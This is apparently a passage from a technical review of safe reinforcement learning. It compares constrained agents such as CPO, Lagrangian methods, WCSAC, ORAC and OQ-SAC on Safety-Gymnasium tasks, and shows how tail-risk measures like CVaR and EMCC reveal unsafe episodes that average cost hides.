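The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. CPO on PointGoal1 is the clearest example of a misleading average. Its mean cost of 19 satisfies the constraint, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139, while the other 90% averaged only about 6.

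Cost was most concentrated in a few episodes for the agents that earned the least reward. A cost of 455 in 1,000 steps means the robot was violating a constraint for nearly half the episode, unless it violated several at once. One possible explanation is that a robot that has not learned the task usually stays out of hazards but occasionally stops inside one and remains there.

In a second set of tests, Tetteh and Fleming compared PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and a new agent called OQ-SAC on four navigation tasks. No return exceeded 8, and CVaR 0.1 ranged from 76 to 475. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR 0.1 of 204. CVaR 0.1 can be at most ten times the mean, and this result reaches that limit, allowing for rounding, so practically all of the agent's cost came from a tenth of its episodes.

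However, most of these agents had already failed on average cost. Across the two sets of tests, 18 of the 21 navigation results have a mean cost above 25, so an ordinary results table would have shown that those agents were unsafe. The three exceptions are CPO on PointGoal1, with a return of 2.9, and OQ-SAC and SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1, with returns of −0.1 and 0.0. On the published averages, no navigation agent had an unsafe tail while doing its task well and keeping its mean cost within the limit.

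Mean cost also hides high-cost episodes on the velocity tasks, though these cases are milder. PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost on Hopper was 7.5 over three runs, so no run can have averaged more than 22.5, but at least one had a CVaR 0.1 above 25.

### Four kinds of stricter constraint

The standard algorithms limit average cost, so they have no reason to control the tail. Tetteh and Fleming therefore tried four families of stricter or tail-aware constraints:

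- Feasibility gating predicts whether a violation lies ahead. It pursues return where the robot can stay safe and reduces the predicted violation elsewhere. One version follows RESPO.
- Budget as state is a form of Sauté, in which the agent observes how much of its budget remains.
- A tail-driven Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier using the ten most recent training episodes. One version uses their CVaR 0.1, which for ten episodes is simply the cost of the worst one. Another uses the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
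- A quantile critic predicts 32 points of the distribution of future cost for each state and action, and the policy pays a penalty based on the highest of them.

All four families failed on PointGoal1. As the constraint tightened, return fell towards zero, but CVaR 0.1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 fully evaluated policies, one of which was unconstrained, was tail-safe. The last two families also failed on PointButton1, where CVaR 0.1 stayed between 200 and 420.

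The full archive holds 38 training runs, each with a different configuration and a single seed. The search is therefore broad, but it gives little evidence of how reliably any one configuration fails.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may occupy places the robot has to pass through, so any penalty on hazards also penalizes the task, but they note that the experiment does not isolate the cause. This explanation would account for the lost return, but a robot that gave up the task to avoid hazards should at least have had low-cost episodes. Agents that have low return and are also unsafe, like P3O's in OmniSafe's table, look more like the result of failed training.

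### Safe tails on the velocity tasks

On the velocity tasks, several methods kept even the worst episodes within the limit. Each cell below gives return, mean cost and CVaR 0.1:

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2868, 0, 0 | 3255, 308, 597 | 3146, 548, 581 |
| Hopper | 877, 0.1, 1.0 | 1164, 70, 97 | 517, 7.5, 18 |
| Ant | 2656, 0.9, 0.9 | 2909, 2.9, 6.1 | 171, 4.1, 15 |
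| Walker2d | 1617, 2.4, 10.7 | 1273, 1.6, 6.8 | 551, 52, 54 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a CVaR 0.1 of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only the average episode cost, was tail-safe on Ant and Walker2d.

OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR soft actor-critic) penalizes each action according to the highest quarter of its predicted future costs. While collecting experience, it also shifts its actions towards ones that might turn out better than current estimates suggest.

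Neither feature was essential on its own. The agents were still tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper when the penalty was based on the average predicted cost, and also when the shift in actions was removed. On Hopper, both simpler versions had higher returns (1,246 and 1,162) than the full version (877).

All three versions kept the multiplier fixed, which probably matters more. On HalfCheetah the multiplier was 25, so each unsafe step reduced the penalized return by 25, while a step at the speed limit adds only about 3. Exceeding the limit could therefore hardly ever increase the return. Unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, this one didn't fall when the cost dropped below the budget of 25, so the agent had no incentive to use the budget.

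Somebody has to choose a fixed multiplier for each task, which is the difficulty that constraints were meant to remove. Tetteh and Fleming used 20 to 30 on the velocity tasks and 0.06 to 0.15 on the navigation tasks, where rewards are much smaller. They chose a fixed multiplier after one run on Ant with an adjustable multiplier reached a return of 2,715 during training but had a final return of −628 in evaluation.

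### Training with a lower limit

A designer can also leave a margin by training with a lower limit than the one that matters. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with internal limits of 25, 10 and 5, then tested whether the resulting policies had a CVaR 0.1 of at most 25. The table lists the tail-safe policy with the highest return in each case:

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
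|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1693, with a limit of 10 | None |
| Hopper | 1000, with a limit of 5 | 1319, with a limit of 5 |

These results, each from one seed, show that limiting only the average cost can keep even the worst episodes safe on these tasks, though on HalfCheetah the return was much lower than OQ-SAC's 2,868.

Nothing guaranteed a safe tail at these settings. With an average cost of 5, CVaR 0.1 can still be as high as 50. It is guaranteed to stay at or below 25, whatever the distribution of cost, only when the average is 2.5 or less.

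Tetteh and Fleming did not run this comparison on navigation tasks. On PointGoal1, the cost of TRPO-Lagrangian's worst episodes was 2.3 times its mean episode cost. If that ratio stayed the same, a mean of about 11 would be low enough. But the ratio could easily rise as the limit tightens. CPO had a much lower mean cost on the same task, and the cost of its worst episodes was 7.3 times that mean.

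*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tests a slightly lower limit, 20 instead of 25, on both kinds of task. PPO-Lagrangian's average costs on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks were all between 18.5 and 20.8. The agents therefore stayed close to the new limit, as they usually do to the old one, and their average costs were about 5 below 25.

Return was 23.5 on the Goal task but only 1.8 on Push and 2.6 on Button. The paper attributes these low returns to the limit of 20 and argues for choosing limits task by task. The limit can explain only part of the result, because in OmniSafe's table PPO-Lagrangian earned 4.6 on PointButton1 and 0.3 on CarButton1 with a limit of 25.

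Much lower limits seem to harm learning. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that with a limit of 0 on Safety Gym tasks, training became unstable and the Lagrangian methods could not earn a reasonable reward. CPO also lost much of its reward under the negative limits in *AutoCost*.

### Episodes that are both safe and rewarding

Tetteh and Fleming attribute the contrast between the two kinds of task to how often an agent produces an episode that is both within budget and high in return. In 200 evaluation episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d. The median returns of those safe episodes were 2,931 and 2,962. On PointGoal2, safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

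Part of this account is true by definition. If ten or more of 100 episodes have a cost above 25, the average cost of the worst ten must also be above 25. A tail-safe agent must therefore keep at least 91 of its 100 evaluation episodes within budget. The experiments also show that on the velocity tasks an agent can do this and still earn a high return, probably because it only has to run slightly slower. Tetteh and Fleming present the pattern as an association and note that every task with a controllable tail was a velocity task, so other differences between the two families could be responsible.

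To separate the effect of hazards from other differences, they varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, which normally has eight. They trained one OQ-SAC agent for each number:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return of those episodes | CVaR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
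| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

Except for the agent with two hazards, the tail grew as hazards were added. No setting was tail-safe, even with a single hazard, so the test didn't find a number of hazards at which control becomes possible. The agent with two hazards never learned the task. It stayed within budget in 94% of episodes, but the other 6% must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce its CVaR 0.1. One of the five runs failed, which also shows how little a single seed can establish.

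The multiplier stayed at 0.06, which limits the test further. With eight hazards, the agent earned a return of 26.8, almost the same as the 27.2 in OmniSafe's table for plain TRPO, which ignores cost. This suggests the penalty was too weak to change the agent's behaviour much. Adding hazards under a weak penalty should increase cost, even if a stronger one could have controlled it.

With eight hazards, safe episodes earned slightly more reward than unsafe ones (27.7 against about 26.3). So in the standard arena, about a third of layouts produced episodes that were both safe and rewarding. These may just be the layouts where few hazards lay in the robot's way.

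### Earlier limits on the tail

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) had limited the tail directly five years earlier with worst-case soft actor-critic (*WCSAC*). Their method replaces the average future cost in the constraint with its CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.1, the agent must keep the average cost of its worst 10% of outcomes within the limit. At α = 1, the constraint is the ordinary one on average cost.

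They tested it in a simplified Safety Gym arena with one fixed hazard, one fixed goal and a limit of 15. Each figure below comes from 300 episodes over three seeds:

| Agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (ignores cost) | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
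| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

Nearly all of SAC-Lagrangian's average episode cost of 14.3 came from the worst tenth of its episodes, although the average alone suggests an agent that settles at the limit. Limiting the average cost reduced it by a third relative to the agent that ignored cost, but made the cost of the worst tenth of episodes 2.5 times as high.

WCSAC with α = 0.1 had a CVaR 0.1 of 14.3, just inside the limit of 15. This may be boundary-hugging in the tail instead of the average, which would explain the mean cost of only 1.4. But the agents with α = 0.9 and α = 0.5 finished far inside their own limits, so the closeness at α = 0.1 could be a coincidence.

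WCSAC has to predict the tail in order to limit it, and the original version assumes that future cost follows a normal distribution. At α = 0.1, its estimate is

CVaR 0.1 ≈ mean + 1.755 × standard deviation

For the policy with 90 episodes at 0 and 10 episodes at 100, the standard deviation is 30, so the estimate is about 63, although the true value is 100. An agent could therefore appear to meet a tail limit of 70 while its worst episodes averaged 100.

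*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) makes the related objection that a penalty based on the network's estimate of the tail stays too weak if the network underestimates the tail early in training. Its method instead updates the multiplier from the costs of actual episodes. When Tetteh and Fleming ran a WCSAC agent with the normal approximation and a fixed multiplier, it was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant but had a CVaR 0.1 of 180 on Hopper.

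### A navigation agent with a controlled tail

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that the tail of the cost distribution can be controlled in navigation tasks. Its algorithm, ORAC, builds on WCSAC and is the basis for OQ-SAC. Limiting the tail can make an agent so cautious that it may never explore enough to find a good safe policy, and ORAC addresses this problem.

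They illustrate this with a small maze. A short route usually costs 2, but costs 20 if a guard is present, which happens in 10% or 15% of episodes. A long route always costs 4. The limit is 5. The short route meets it on average, with a mean cost of 3.8 or 4.7 depending on how often the guard appears, but costs 20 in the worst 5% of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in every run. With the guard present in 10% of episodes, WCSAC found the long route in only 30% of runs, and in the others it could get stuck and take neither route. ORAC found the long route in 80% of runs. The same difficulty could explain why returns collapsed in the 2026 experiments with stricter constraints.

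McCarthy and colleagues also trained agents on modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with ten seeds each. Episodes lasted 400 steps and the limit was 10, which is the same rate per step as 25 in 1,000. These are the results for agents that limited the worst 25% of episodes, with SAC-Lagrangian for comparison:

| Task and agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
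| PointGoal1, WCSAC | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| PointGoal1, ORAC | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| PointButton1, WCSAC | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| PointButton1, ORAC | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

On PointGoal1, ORAC brought the average cost of its worst quarter of episodes down to the limit, with a return only about 7% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's. On PointButton1, it brought that average close to the limit. Its mean cost ended well below the limit on both tasks.

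A limit on the average cost of the worst 25% of episodes is easier to meet than one on the worst 10%. An ORAC agent with a CVaR 0.25 of 10 could have a CVaR 0.1 as high as 25, or 2.5 times its limit. Each step also covered more simulated time than usual, so a robot crossing a hazard incurred cost on fewer steps. Even so, these worst-case costs are far smaller than the 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit found in 2026, and these agents did their tasks.

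### Training time and action noise

Training time may account for some of the difference. McCarthy and colleagues trained for 5 million steps and OmniSafe's table uses 10 million, but Tetteh and Fleming trained for 1 million or less. On PointGoal1, their TRPO-Lagrangian agents had a return of 25.7 and a cost of 47, compared with 18.5 and 23.0 in OmniSafe's table. A multiplier that had not yet risen enough to bring cost down would produce this result. With 20 episodes per update, the multiplier changes only 50 times in a million steps, compared with 500 times in 10 million.

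More training doesn't seem to help every algorithm. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, trained SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 for 10 million steps and still measured an average cost of 57. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost fell to 27 in their tests, but its return was −1.6. They evaluated each agent on only 10 episodes, so these figures are rough.

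The 2026 evaluation also removed the random variation in actions used during training. This should lower the measured cost on a velocity task, as in the earlier HalfCheetah example. In navigation it could raise the cost, because a robot that random variation would eventually have moved out of a hazard might now stay there. Tetteh and Fleming don't report evaluations with the variation left in, so the size of this effect is unknown.

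### Long stays inside a hazard

CVaR shows how unevenly cost falls across episodes, but not how unsafe steps are grouped within an episode. Eckel and colleagues designed expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to measure this. For each training episode, they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over a third of training. Their published figures include only the worst 10% of batches.

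In the 2026 study's illustration, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest unsafe run is 8 steps on one and 3 on the other. The researchers consider the path with the longer run more harmful and less useful for learning, because an agent that repeatedly crosses the safety boundary learns more precisely where the boundary is. On this view, staying near the boundary during training has a benefit.

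On PointGoal1, EMCC reverses the ranking by average cost. TRPO-Lagrangian ended training with an average cost of 27, less than half of SAC-Lagrangian's 57. But its EMCC in the last third of training was 0.39, compared with 0.10 for SAC-Lagrangian. This means that in its worst batches, a robot was continuously unsafe for about 39% of an episode. Together with the negative return, this is consistent with a robot stuck inside a hazard. Yang and colleagues saw this in the paths of an agent early in training, which sometimes entered the hazard and could not get out.

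The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRPO-Lagrangian, because its batches held 10 episodes and SAC-Lagrangian's held one. The highest of 10 values tends to be larger than a single value, even if the agents behave alike.

A low EMCC does not by itself show that an agent is safe, either. In a small test arena that Eckel and colleagues built, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden area. On one level it finished with a cost of 9 in episodes of at most 50 steps, well above the limit of 5. Its EMCC was still the lowest of the five algorithms in the later stages, at 0.18 (9/50), because the agent made one short crossing per episode. They therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

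### Near misses

Five invented robots show what each measure can separate:

| Robot | Mean cost | CVaR 0.1 | Longest unsafe run, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips hazards for one step, 25 times per episode | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Spends 25 steps in one hazard per episode | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Spends 250 steps in one hazard, in one episode out of ten | 25 | 250 | 250 |
| Passes a centimetre outside every hazard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
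| Stays far away from every hazard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Average cost does not distinguish the first three robots from one another. CVaR distinguishes the third from the other two, whether a researcher reports it after training, as in the 2026 study and the ORAC results, or builds it into the constraint, as in WCSAC. The longest unsafe run distinguishes all three. No measure in the table distinguishes the last two robots, because a near miss has zero cost regardless of how close the robot came to incurring one.

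A limit on the tail may still affect how far agents stay from hazards. The imprecise robot in the earlier example aimed 0.039 outside a hazard's rim to enter it on only 2.5% of passes. If a tail limit required it to enter a tenth as often, it would have to aim 0.056 outside. Yang and colleagues saw a difference of this kind, which the cost statistics could not show, when they plotted the paths of their trained agents. SAC-Lagrangian's agents still took risks near the hazard to gain return, while those of WCSAC with α = 0.1 tended to keep away from it.

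An agent with precise control can satisfy even the strictest tail limit while staying close to the boundary. OQ-SAC's agents on HalfCheetah had a CVaR 0.1 of zero in every run. Their average return was 2,868, so if the current speed limit of 3.21 applied, they ran at at least 89% of it.
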